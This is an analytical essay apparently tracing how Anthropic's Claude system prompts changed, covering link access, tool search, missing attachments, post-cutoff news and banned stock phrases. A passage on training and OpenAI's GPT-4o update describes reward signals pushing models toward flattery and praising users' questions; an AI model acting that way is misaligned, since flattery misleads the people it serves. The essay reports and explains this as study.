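The first half of the instruction is closer to product information than to a patch. The same model snapshot can open links in one product and not in another, depending on which tools the developer has connected, so training alone can't establish whether the model can open links in a given product. A careful model could infer that it can't open them if its instructions include no suitable tool, but telling it is more reliable. The second half is a patch because it has the model request the missing text instead of guessing.

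Haiku 3's published prompt, which is only seven sentences long, never included the instruction. This doesn't show that Haiku 3 could open links, and nothing else in the prompt suggests that it could. The second Haiku 3.5 prompt, which Anthropic probably adapted from Sonnet 3.7's, also lacks the instruction.

### Whether the statement or the limitation went first

The statement was gone by the Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 24, 2025, but the limitation remained. Anthropic still assumed in that prompt's restriction on citations that Claude had no access to search. Anthropic launched web search on March 20, 2025, at first only for paying users in the United States, and extended it to other countries and free users over the following months. Even the first users to get web search therefore went at least 24 days without either the statement or the tool, and free users went longer.

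The date when Claude could first fetch a whole page in the apps is less clear. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which list changes to the apps since August 2025, don't give one. In August 2025, Anthropic instructed Opus 4.1 to send users with questions about Claude Code to an online guide. In the Sonnet 4.5 prompt of September 29, it told Claude to try to check the guide before giving any advice, so Claude could probably read web pages by then. The list of 23 tools that Willison obtained from Claude in April 2026 includes both `web_search` and `web_fetch`.

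Anthropic may have removed the statement early because it was preparing to launch search. If all users shared one core prompt, a flat statement that Claude couldn't open links would have conflicted with the instructions for the new tool. The timing fits this explanation, though Anthropic left the restriction on citations in place.

Alternatively, Sonnet 3.7 may have learned to say when it couldn't open a link, which would have made the instruction unnecessary. The archive contains no evidence for or against this. If the model had not learned this, its users were more likely than Sonnet 3.5 users to receive invented summaries during those weeks.

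### What Claude can open now

Claude can now read many web pages. It can open ordinary public pages with `web_fetch` if that tool is on. Pages that require signing in are harder, because a tool on Anthropic's servers doesn't have the user's login. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, avoids this problem by working in the user's own browser.

| Date | Who could use Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | First users of an experimental version |
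| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 subscribers to Max, a paid plan |
| September 29, 2025 | The remaining Max subscribers on the waiting list |
| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers |
| December 18, 2025 | Subscribers to all paid plans |

Claude can also read private material through connectors, which link it to a user's accounts with other services. For example, the Microsoft 365 connector lets Claude search and read a user's work documents. If none of these methods is available, the user can still paste the text, as Anthropic recommended in 2024.

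Videos remain a weak point. None of the 23 tools on Willison's list has a name that refers to video, though `bash_tool` runs commands and might be able to extract still frames from an uploaded video. Even then, Claude would see a series of pictures and would need another program to transcribe the sound. Claude can also fetch the page a video is on and read the title, the description and any transcript, but its summary could still sound as if it had watched the video.

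Anthropic's current prompts can also confuse Claude about what it can read. In the Opus 5 prompt of November 9, 2026, Anthropic tells Claude that it can search an online guide to Claude Tag (a version of Claude for the workplace chat program Slack) and nearby pages. A few sentences later, Anthropic says that Claude "has no documentation access". The published version is for chats with web search off, so the second statement is presumably correct. If Claude followed the first, it might describe a guide it hadn't opened, the error the 2024 statement was meant to prevent.

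Anthropic handles a similar situation much better in the same prompt's rules on over-the-counter medicine for children. If web search is available, Claude has to find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic added these rules between July and October 2026.

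Unlike the 2024 statement, the rules on medicine remain correct whether or not Claude has the tool, and they also cover a search that fails. Failed attempts matter for links too, because a page may be offline or restricted to subscribers, and a model that can't open it can still guess its contents from the address. Anthropic could extend the rule to all links by telling Claude to describe a page only after receiving its text, but the Opus 5 prompt contains no such general rule.

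### Denying an ability that Claude has

In the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction against the opposite error, in which Claude says it lacks access to something it can reach. Claude must use `tool_search` to look for a suitable tool before concluding that it has no access to something, such as the user's location, calendar, files or past conversations. It may say "I don't have access" only if the search finds nothing.

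| | Claude acts as if it has access | Claude says it has no access |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable tool exists | Correct, if Claude uses the tool | False denial (target of the 2026 instruction) |
| No suitable tool exists | Invented contents (target of the 2024 statement) | Correct |

Claude can make this mistake because it may not see all its tools at first. Willison inferred from the new instruction that the chat app was using a method Anthropic had described to developers in November 2025, which keeps the descriptions of some tools out of the prompt until Claude needs them. If there were 200 tools with descriptions of 300 tokens each, including them all would take 60,000 tokens in every chat. Loading only the three that a chat needed would take 900, plus a little for the search tool.

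Suppose a user who has connected a calendar asks what is on it tomorrow:

1. Claude receives the question, but the description of the calendar tool isn't in its prompt. Without the instruction, it might reply that it can't see the user's calendar.
2. Claude instead calls `tool_search` with a query such as "calendar".
3. The software compares the query with the tools it has held back and returns the description of the calendar tool.
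4. Claude calls that tool and receives tomorrow's appointments.
5. Claude answers the question.

If step 3 returns no suitable tool, Claude can correctly say that it has no access to the calendar.

A sentence like the one from 2024 would make this error more likely, because a model told it can't open links has little reason to look for a tool that opens them. The 2026 instruction tells Claude how to find out whether it has such a tool, so Anthropic doesn't have to rewrite the instruction whenever it adds a tool or a user connects a new service.

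Anthropic applied the same idea to actions. If a user asks Claude to send a message or add something to a to-do list, Claude has to look for a connected service that can do it, and should offer a draft for the user to copy only if there isn't one.

The check depends on how well the search works. If Claude searched for "diary" and the software failed to match this with a calendar tool, Claude would deny having access, and more confidently than before because it had checked. Each search also takes time, even when it finds nothing. A tool that Claude finds may still not work, so Claude also has to report any errors honestly.

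By October 30, 2026, the check was missing from the published Opus 5 prompt. Anthropic may have decided that newer models didn't need it, or may have moved it to the unpublished instructions for tools. The second seems more likely, because the check only makes sense in chats where `tool_search` is available.

Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a user's unofficial comparison of two prompts from the spring of 2026, shows some of this unpublished text. It includes instructions to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even when Claude feels confident, and not to end a reply by offering to look up something the user has already asked for. If the text is authentic, Anthropic was by then more concerned about Claude failing to use the web than about Claude pretending to have used it.

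### Missing images and files

Anthropic also warned Claude that a prompt may imply that an image is present when the user has forgotten to upload it, and that Claude "has to check for itself". The earliest published prompt with this warning appears to be the one for Opus 4.5, dated November 24, 2025.

The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from five days earlier don't contain the reminder. On January 18, 2026, Anthropic revised the prompts for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It kept the reminder in the Opus prompt but didn't add it to the other two. Anthropic may have seen the fault mainly in Opus, or it may not have copied the sentence across. It added the reminder to Sonnet's prompt with version 4.6 in February.

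| Prompt | Reminder | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, November 2025 and January 2026 | None | 0 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 and January 2026 | An image may be missing | 38 |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, February to April 2026 | An image may be missing | 38 |
| Opus 5, July to November 2026 | A file may be missing | 25 |

The new wording covers documents and spreadsheets as well as images. Anthropic probably introduced it by June 2026, since it also appears in the comparison on Diffchecker.

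Checking for a file can be more complicated than checking for an image. An image the user has shared is normally part of the model's input, so Claude only has to notice whether there is one. A file may instead be in separate storage that Claude can read only with a tool. If Claude looked only at the conversation, it might say that a file was missing when the user had uploaded it. The prompts on Diffchecker allude to this separate storage when they tell Claude not to confuse users with remarks such as "the file is on disk instead of in my context window".

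In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic also told Claude to ask for a missing attachment. Anthropic generally wanted that model to attempt a task without asking questions first, except when it couldn't answer without the missing information, such as when a message "references an attachment that isn't there". Without this exception, the general instruction might have encouraged Claude to guess what the attachment contained.

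When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported how often its models make this error. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

As with obscure facts, ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Every test question comes with its image, so a model never earns a point by saying the image is missing. GPT-5's result suggests that training can remove most of this fault, but the model still answered about one in eleven questions about a chart it had never received.

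The CharXiv figures don't apply directly to Claude, and people who forget an attachment may phrase their questions differently from those in a benchmark. Even a rare error could justify a 25-word reminder, since an invented description of a medical scan or a contract could do real harm. The Opus 5 prompt still included the reminder in November 2026, almost two years after Anthropic dropped the statement about links.

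## Elections and other events after training

Claude has no memory of news from after its training, so when a user mentions such news, it may call a true report a rumor or deny it. Anthropic has added general rules for discussing later events to Claude's system prompts, along with notes about particular events. The most prominent note stated who won the 2024 US presidential election. Anthropic removed it as new models' training data covered more of Donald Trump's second term.

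### Why models misjudge recent news

A model's training text includes little about the last few months before the cutoff because people have had little time to write about them. For example, Anthropic gives the end of January 2025 as Sonnet 4's reliable knowledge cutoff. Trump took office on January 20, so the training text covers 11 days of his new presidency after four years of Joe Biden's. If people wrote about the sitting president at a steady rate, more than 99% of those passages from Biden's inauguration to the cutoff would describe Biden.

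True news can also look like a user's mistake. Suppose a model's training text ends in April 2024, when Biden was running for the Democrats, and a user asks that September about Kamala Harris's campaign for president. The question would look the same if the user were confused or had fallen for a hoax, and developers train models to correct false assumptions, so the model might wrongly correct the user. Anthropic puts the current date in the system prompt, from which the model could infer that it has missed several months of news, but it has to do so each time.

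### Stated cutoffs and actual knowledge

A model's declared cutoff can differ from the date its reliable knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that date using time-sensitive factual questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the estimate was September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's self-reported cutoff was September 2021. The researchers suggest that the training data may have included some text from 2024, but too little for reliable knowledge.

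The model declined to answer 5.9% of questions about events before the measured cutoff and 32.2% of questions about later events. It therefore attempted about two-thirds of the questions it had no reliable knowledge about. Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-4 declined far more often.

A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowing of anything later. But the paper warns that a model's actual knowledge may extend up to a few months further, so researchers testing forecasts could mistake a memory for a prediction. It recommends treating the release date as the latest possible cutoff, except where the developer has updated the system prompt.

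*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what models know about 2,226 facts with what they claim to know. It focuses on backtesting, in which investors test a strategy on past data. A model that knows how prices later moved can spoil the test, even if it claims not to know. The main comparison covers GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3, but no Claude model.

Anthropic's patches address whether a model accepts a real event from after its training when a user mentions it. None of these three papers reports how often models do this, though the refusal rates come closest. In Anthropic's apps, Claude doesn't have to estimate its cutoff, because the system prompt states it. Anthropic also warns Opus 5 that users can switch models during a chat, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may be accurate for the model that wrote it.

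### The rule about rumors

In the July 2024 prompt for Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic told Claude to answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would when talking to someone from the current date. Such a person would know they had missed some news. The prompt had no instructions for how Claude should respond when a user told it about that news.

On September 9, Anthropic added an instruction that Claude should never describe "purported events or news stories" from after its cutoff as unverified or as rumors, and should just tell the user its cutoff date. This was the only change Anthropic marked in that version, which suggests it was responding to a specific fault. Between the two prompts, Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race and Harris had become the Democratic candidate. Anthropic hasn't said whether this news prompted the change, but a model trained on text up to April would have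 had reason to doubt the news.

Anthropic expanded the rule on October 22, two weeks before the election. It added that Claude should not imply that an event after its cutoff had only allegedly happened or that a report of it was inaccurate. Claude could discuss the event as the user presented it, without confirming or denying it and without repeating its cutoff date. Letting Claude leave out the date probably corrected a side effect of the September wording, which had Claude state its cutoff whenever a user asked about recent news.

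| Prompt | What Claude should do about later events |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would |
| Sonnet 3.5, September 2024 | Never call them unverified or rumors, and state the cutoff |
| Sonnet 3.5, October and November 2024 | Never imply that they are false, and discuss them without confirming or denying them |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Say that it can't know either way |
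| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| Opus 5, July to November 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that it can't verify without search |

Anthropic had removed the ban on calling news a rumor by February 2025, but it added a more general rule with the same purpose three months later, so the three months without either rule are weak evidence that training had fixed the problem. In September 2025, Anthropic dropped the general rule from Sonnet 4.5's first prompt and told Claude to search instead. By November 19, the published prompt again included an instruction to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after training, because Claude couldn't verify them with search off.

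A drawback of neutrality is that Claude has to treat true reports and hoaxes alike. Neutrality is reasonable when a user says that a famous singer died last week, since Claude can't know whether that's true. If a user says that an inventor built a perpetual motion machine last week, Claude has good reason to reject the claim, but the October 2024 wording, read literally, didn't allow Claude to call it inaccurate. The Opus 5 wording gives Claude more freedom to reject the claim, because Claude doesn't need a search to know that such a machine is impossible.

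### The note on the 2024 election

Anthropic used the first system prompts for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, dated May 22, 2025, to tell Claude that Trump had defeated Harris in the 2024 presidential election and had taken office on January 20, 2025. It instructed Claude to mention this only when relevant.

Both events came before the models' cutoff, so Claude should already have known about them, at least faintly. The note gave it a firm basis for answering directly. The same prompts also told Claude to answer questions about elected officials with its latest information and add that things might have changed. Without the note, a user who asked who was president might have received the right name with a needless caveat, or the wrong name.

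The published Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 2025 doesn't include the note about the election, although that model's knowledge ended in October 2024, just before the vote. But Breunig found the election result in the full prompt that Johnson had extracted before Claude 4 came out. Anthropic must have added the note without publishing the change, or used it in a version that the archive doesn't cover.

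One of the two Haiku 3.5 prompts gives a cutoff at the start of December 2024 and lists Trump's election, the 2024 World Series and AI news from late 2024 as events very close to that date. Claude was to answer questions about them but say that its information might be limited. Anthropic was evidently aware that a model's training data can include an event but few details about it.

The next table compares the published prompts with the amount of Trump's second term that came before each model's stated cutoff.

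| Model | Stated cutoff | Days of Trump's second term before the cutoff | Election note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | End of October 2024 | 0 | No |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | End of January 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | End of May 2025 | 131 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | 131 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Beginning of August 2025 | About 190 | No |
| Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 376 | No |
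| Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 496 | No |

Anthropic never removed the note when it revised the published prompt of a model in the table. It first left the note out with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, brought it back for Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and left it out again for Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later.

### New training data as the explanation

In April 2026, Willison wrote that without the note, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it knew that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. He didn't include an example of the error. A model that has read thousands of corrections of that false claim may apply the same correction to a later claim of victory that is true, much as it might recite the solution to a famous puzzle after a user has changed the conditions. Willison attributed the note's removal for Opus 4.7 to that model's new cutoff of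 January 2026.

In the prompt revisions of January 18, 2026, Anthropic kept the note for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge ended in January 2025, but still left it out for Opus 4.5, whose knowledge ended four months later. If Anthropic had just wanted a shorter prompt, it would probably have deleted the note from all three.

The note in Opus 4.6's prompt is harder to explain, since Opus 4.5 has the same stated cutoff but no note. Anthropic may have removed the note too early, learned that Opus 4.5 sometimes got the president wrong, and restored it for the next model. It may also have copied the note from another prompt without testing whether Opus 4.6 needed it. Or the two models may have learned different amounts about early 2025, which a shared cutoff doesn't rule out. The archive doesn't show which of these happened.

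Even with this exception, the election note shows the clearest link between a dropped instruction and new training data. Outsiders have to guess what Anthropic changed in training for the patches on counting and puzzles. For the election note, Anthropic states the training cutoff in the same prompt, so anyone can compare it with the date of the event. The model also needs only enough text that mentions the result, not a new skill.

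Training a model on text about one election doesn't teach it to accept later unexpected events. Anthropic needed another note in the system prompt as soon as an important event happened after a new model's training cutoff.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and three days later it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. In the first Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24, Anthropic described these events and explained that Claude knew of them only from this notice. It told Claude to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly" if a user asked, and not to deny that the suspension happened.

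The notice is partly product information, but it is also a patch because it tells Claude not to deny the suspension. A report that a government forced an American company to withdraw its best models three days after their release is easy to mistake for fiction. Under the general rule alone, Claude would have neither confirmed nor denied the suspension, and users might have thought it was being evasive about its maker.

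Anthropic allowed for the notice going out of date by telling Claude that things might have changed since, and that it should look for newer information if it could search. The election note had no such provision. Another passage in the July prompt did become outdated. On November 9, it still described the practice of redirecting some Fable 5 queries to Opus 5 as "very recent".

If Anthropic treats the notice as it treated the election note, it will remove the notice once a model's training text covers the summer of 2026 well. Newer models are also released sooner after their training cutoffs. Opus 5 came out less than two months after its stated cutoff, compared with more than eight months for Opus 4.6. But people keep using a model for months after its release, and the time since its cutoff grows as they do.

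The US midterm elections took place on November 3, 2026. Six days later, Anthropic added guidance to the Opus 5 prompt on helping people decide how to vote, but no election results. A short notice works for one event that many users will ask about, but Anthropic could hardly list the winners of hundreds of races in every chat. When search is off, Claude has to apply the general rule to questions about those races.

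## Stock openers and overused phrases

Claude can give a correct answer and still irritate people by wording every reply the same way. Anthropic has tried to stop this since the first archive entries in July 2024, but the wording it objects to keeps changing. It first told Claude to avoid "Certainly!" and other cheerful openers, and by October 2026 it was telling Claude to avoid whole sentence patterns.

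The problem with these phrases is how often Claude uses them, so a reader can't see it in a single reply. People use the same phrases all the time without annoying anyone, and none of them is an error in the way a wrong letter count is.

### Which phrases Anthropic banned, and when

| Published prompts | What Claude had to avoid |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, July and September 2024 | Opening with "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" or "Sure!"; apologizing when it refuses |
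| Sonnet 3.5, October and November 2024 | "I aim to be direct", "I need to be honest" and similar statements |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Apparently no list |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, May to August 2025 | Opening with praise for a question, idea or observation |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, September 2025 to January 2026 | No list |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | "Genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" |
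| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | No list |
| Opus 5, July 2026, and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The same three words, now with a reason |
| Opus 5, October and November 2026 | The same three words, plus several sentence patterns and stock phrases |

In the first version, Anthropic gave five examples of filler and singled out "Certainly", telling Claude not to start a reply with it "in any way". In a separate line, Anthropic told Claude that if it couldn't or wouldn't do a task, it had to say so without apologizing, and to avoid opening with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize".

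Anthropic removed both lines on October 22, 2024, in the prompt for the new version of Sonnet 3.5, and added a ban on statements about Claude's own candor, with ten examples ranging from "I aim to" to "I should be direct". The old sentence about fillers had told Claude to respond "directly" to all messages. Anthropic reused most of that sentence's opening for the new ban but left out "directly", possibly to avoid encouraging a model that already talked too much about being direct.

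The ban of May 22, 2025 told Claude never to start by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". Anthropic put it at the end of the prompt, just before the sentence telling Claude it was about to be connected with a person. Anthropic left the ban out of Sonnet 4.5's first prompt, on September 29. That prompt told Claude it might forget its instructions in long conversations and that Anthropic might then add reminders to the user's messages. The archive doesn't include the text of those reminders, so the ban may have moved there.

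The ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" began with the Opus 4.6 prompt on February 5, 2026. The Opus 4.5 prompt of January 18 didn't have it. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.7 in April, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused these words. Fable 5's prompt in June didn't have the ban either, but it was back in the first Opus 5 prompt on July 24.

This time Anthropic explained the ban, saying that Claude is "honest by default", so it can just state its point, and that words meant to convince people of its honesty "come off as disingenuous". This explanation fits "honestly" and "genuinely" better than "straightforward", which usually describes a task.

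The bans on fillers and praise applied only to the opening of a reply, so Claude could still call a question excellent in its second sentence, but the ban on the three words applies to the whole reply. Taken literally, it would stop Claude from describing a bus route as straightforward, or from suggesting "honestly" to someone who wanted another word for "frankly". Askell's warning about absolute wording probably applies here, and Anthropic would be satisfied if Claude used the words much less often.

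In November 2025 Anthropic returned to the subject of apologies, telling Claude that it didn't need to apologize to people who were rude to it. In the January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5, Anthropic added that Claude should own its mistakes without "excessive apology". The 2024 line concerned refusals, where an apology is mostly a formula, while the later ones address the worry that Claude will become submissive when it makes a mistake or someone abuses it.

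### Askell's account of the "Certainly" ban

The "Certainly" ban has the best-documented history of any of these bans, because Askell explained it in the November 2024 interview. The model had learned during training to start almost everything with "Certainly". Askell listed the other fillers too so that the model wouldn't just switch to another affirmation. In Askell's experience, it helps to tell a model never to use the exact phrase it overuses. Anthropic then trained the habit out of the model and removed the line.

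The archive is consistent with this. The ban disappeared in the same prompt that introduced a new model snapshot, so Anthropic could credit retraining for the improvement. That prompt also added a ban on "I aim to be direct", which the new snapshot evidently overused. This second phrase was either new or had become noticeable once training removed the first.

### How training turns a phrase into a habit

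Post-training can make a phrase much more common even if nobody wants Claude to repeat it. Raters compare answers, or a reward model (a second model trained to predict what raters prefer) scores them. If raters slightly prefer answers that sound willing and friendly, "Certainly!" is an easy way to sound like that. It fits in front of almost any answer, so training can reward it in millions of unrelated conversations.

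A simplified calculation shows how a small preference can grow. In a common form of this training, the model tries to raise its reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If answers with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good, the best solution is:

odds after training = odds before × (w / (1 − w))^(1/β)

Here *w* is the share of comparisons that the answer with the phrase wins, and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model change more. The table assumes that the phrase initially appears in 5% of replies and that β is 0.1.

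| Comparisons won by answers with the phrase | Replies with the phrase after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 52% | 10% |
| 55% | 28% |
| 60% | 75% |

In the third row, raters choose the friendlier opening only 55 times in 100, a preference they would hardly notice. The odds that the model uses the phrase start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The ratio 55/45 is about 1.22, and raising it to the tenth power gives 7.4. Multiplying the starting odds by 7.4 gives about 0.39, so the model would now use the phrase in 28% of its replies.

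The numbers are invented, and real training usually stops well before it reaches the best solution. The example leaves out fatigue because raters usually judge one answer, or one pair of answers, at a time. A single "Certainly!" is pleasant enough, but at a rate of 28%, someone who reads 200 replies a month would see it 56 times. The ratings don't reflect that person's annoyance.

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update gives a real example of a reward shifting a model's tone. The company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Praising the user's question is an easy way to get a thumbs-up, though OpenAI wasn't describing a particular phrase.

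Telling Claude to vary its language can't solve this either. Anthropic tried it in October 2024, in the same prompt as the list of ten phrases, by asking Claude to avoid "rote words or phrases" and to vary its wording as people do in conversation. Claude can see what it has already written within a chat, but without a memory feature it can't see its other chats, so it can't notice if it starts each one with "Certainly!" Only the user, or someone at Anthropic looking at many conversations, can see the repetition.

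### Why a banned word may bring a substitute

If training has taught a model to sound agreeable, banning one agreeable word won't remove that tendency. Suppose the second column below shows how a model opens its replies. If a ban removes "Certainly" and changes nothing else, the other openings become more common in proportion to their existing shares.

| Opening | Before the ban | After a ban on "Certainly" |
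|---|---|---|
| "Certainly!" | 50% | 0% |
| "Of course!" | 10% | 20% |
| "Absolutely!" | 5% | 10% |
| "Sure!" | 5% | 10% |
| No filler | 30% | 60% |

In this example, banning "Certainly!" cuts fillers from 70% of replies to 40%, but each of the other fillers becomes twice as common. The real result could be worse, because the tone that made "Certainly!" likely would also make its synonyms more likely than a plain opening. This is why Askell listed several fillers at once.

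Anthropic has dealt with substitutes for banned phrases in three ways. In 2024 it mostly listed examples, including ten variations on "I aim to be direct", but it also described the general category to cover variations it hadn't listed. In May 2025 it gave five adjectives and extended the ban to any other positive one. The February 2026 ban had neither a long list nor a category, so Claude could have written "frankly" or "truly" without breaking it. The explanation Anthropic added in July covers those words too, if Claude applies the reason as well as the rule.

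The prompts contain some signs that, over longer periods, models replace banned phrases with similar ones. Anthropic banned "I need to be honest" in October 2024 and "honestly" in February 2026, and in October 2026 it told Opus 5 to avoid "honest caveat". The last ban is the strongest sign, because Opus 5 had been told not to say "honestly" since its release. A model that can't use "honestly" to make a remark sound trustworthy might call it an "honest caveat" instead. However, Opus 5 may have used both expressions from the start, and Anthropic may have noticed the second one later.

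### Whether naming a word makes Claude use it

A system prompt that tells Claude not to write "genuinely" has to include the word. Because a language model bases each new token on all the text before it, that mention could make Claude slightly more likely to write the word. The instruction has the opposite effect, so the ban works only if the instruction's effect is stronger.

Text in a system prompt can reappear in the model's replies. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl (a kind of salamander) instead. When Willison made the same request, Fable 5.1 repeated the sample answer almost word for word, including the axolotl. He wondered whether the example would also make the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls in general.

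That anecdote is weak evidence about bans, because Anthropic had presented the axolotl as part of a good answer to that same request, whereas it presents "genuinely" as a word to avoid. Askell's experience with "Certainly" suggests that naming a phrase does more good than harm, and Anthropic has kept writing bans of this kind for more than two years. However, it generally advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do.

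Anthropic's prompts also use "genuinely" outside the ban. In April 2026, the company told Opus 4.7 to ask questions first only if a request was "genuinely unanswerable" without more information. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to avoid "genuinely", then asks it to acknowledge people's bad experiences with crisis services "proportionately and genuinely". The October prompt for Opus 5 refers to what is "genuinely contested" in politics. If priming were a serious problem, these uses would be at least as harmful as the ban, because they show Claude the word in normal use.

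Models don't always follow prohibitions. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, they often showed their working even when told not to. Writing out the working helps a model find the answer, and using a favorite adverb doesn't, so a ban on the adverb may be easier to follow. Models may also follow a ban less reliably as a chat gets longer, as Anthropic acknowledged when it told Claude that it might forget its instructions.

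Newer models may follow instructions more closely. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut its detailed advice on how many searches to make (one for a single fact, three to five for a medium task) to a sentence telling Claude to use as many as it needed and no more. Breunig suggested that Claude might have been following the numbers too literally. He also described how the writer Mike Taylor got much better slides from Fable after deleting a good part of the instructions he had written for earlier models. If Claude now follows instructions this closely, a word ban should work better than it did in 2024, but Claude will also be more likely to avoid the word even where it is the right one.

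### How a ban on bullet points may have changed Claude's prose

Breunig's September 2026 comparison of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts gives an example of a style instruction that may have produced a new fault. Breunig thought Fable 5 and Opus 5 were terrible writers and described their prose as bulleted lists without the bullets, with curt points packed into dense paragraphs.

Breunig partly blamed Fable 5's system prompt, which told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullets or numbered lists unless the user asked for them, but didn't explain why. A model that has organized its answer as six separate points can obey by removing the bullets and running the points together, just as it can substitute another word for a banned one. The result is still a list, but harder to read than the original.

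Anthropic relaxed the rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude may use lists when the content is complicated enough for them to help, but should avoid formatting in friendly or emotional chats. Anthropic explained that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal, so Claude can work out that a personal chat calls for connected sentences and that removing the bullets isn't enough.

The explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5. The Opus 5 prompt of July 24 already had the relaxed rule, in the same words Anthropic later used for Fable 5.1, so a strict ban in the published prompt can't have caused Opus 5's dense paragraphs. Training is a more likely cause. Anthropic had discouraged bullets in its prompts for more than a year, and if it also rewarded answers without bullets in training, both models could have learned to write disguised lists.

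Breunig's comparison also shows that the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was new in Fable 5.1's prompt. Willison said the line addressed a common complaint about Claude's style. Neither gave figures for how often Claude used the words.

### The October 2026 patch for Opus 5

On October 30, 2026, fourteen weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic added a paragraph on style to the model's prompt. The company told Claude to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", and to avoid a list of devices it called mannered. The examples below are invented.

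| Device | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Aside between em-dashes | The lease — which began in March — ends in May. | The lease runs from March to May. |
| "Not X, but Y" | The problem is not the engine, but the battery. | The battery is the problem. |
| Colon, then a reveal | One thing explains the noise: a loose belt. | A loose belt is making the noise. |
| Scare quotes around an invented label | You have fallen into the "upgrade trap". | You keep paying for upgrades you don't need. |
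| Stock phrase | It's worth noting that the shop closes at five. | The shop closes at five. |

The July 24 prompt has none of this, so Anthropic wrote the patch after people had been using the model for some time. The paragraph ends with an instruction to use short, direct sentences instead of "compressed or clever phrasing". Breunig had made a similar complaint the month before, but Anthropic hasn't said what prompted the change.

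Earlier bans covered words and openings, which a simple text search can find. Sentence patterns are harder to list, because "not X, but Y" can take thousands of forms, including two separate sentences. The pattern can also be useful, so Claude has to judge whether anyone actually believed X. If a driver has just wrongly said that the engine is broken, "not the engine" corrects the mistake, and a plainer version would leave out the correction.

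Two months earlier, Anthropic had taken a more general approach with Fable 5.1. That model's prompt says every word should add something and cliché phrases typically don't, but the only clichés it names are the three banned words. A general rule like this covers phrases nobody has thought to list. But it relies on Claude recognizing its own clichés, and a phrase Claude overuses across many chats may not look like a cliché in any one of them.

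The rest of the Opus 5 prompt doesn't follow the new advice. It contains several asides between em dashes, including one in the notice about Fable 5's suspension, and it describes a user's political party as "context, not the answer". The instructions are written for a model and aren't expected to read like a chat, but they show that these devices are ordinary in competent writing and that the objection has little to do with any single use.

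### New habits or tired readers?

Anthropic may keep needing new bans because training gives each new model its own set of overused phrases. Another possible explanation is that people get tired of whatever phrase appears most often in a model's responses. In that case, banning it would just make another phrase the most common.

| | Training produces new habits | Readers tire of frequent phrases |
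|---|---|---|
| When new bans should appear | With new models | After people have used a model for a while |
| What the phrases should have in common | A tone that training rewards | Only that they are frequent |
| What a count of replies should show | Large differences between models | Similar rates before and after complaints begin |

The dates mostly suggest that training is the main cause. The bans on "I aim to be direct", on opening with praise and on "genuinely" each first appeared in a new model's first prompt. If fatigue were the main cause, Anthropic would more often have added bans to existing models' prompts, as it did with Opus 5 in October 2026. This evidence is limited because Anthropic tends to rewrite prompts when it releases a model, so it could have waited to address complaints about one model until it wrote the prompt for the next.

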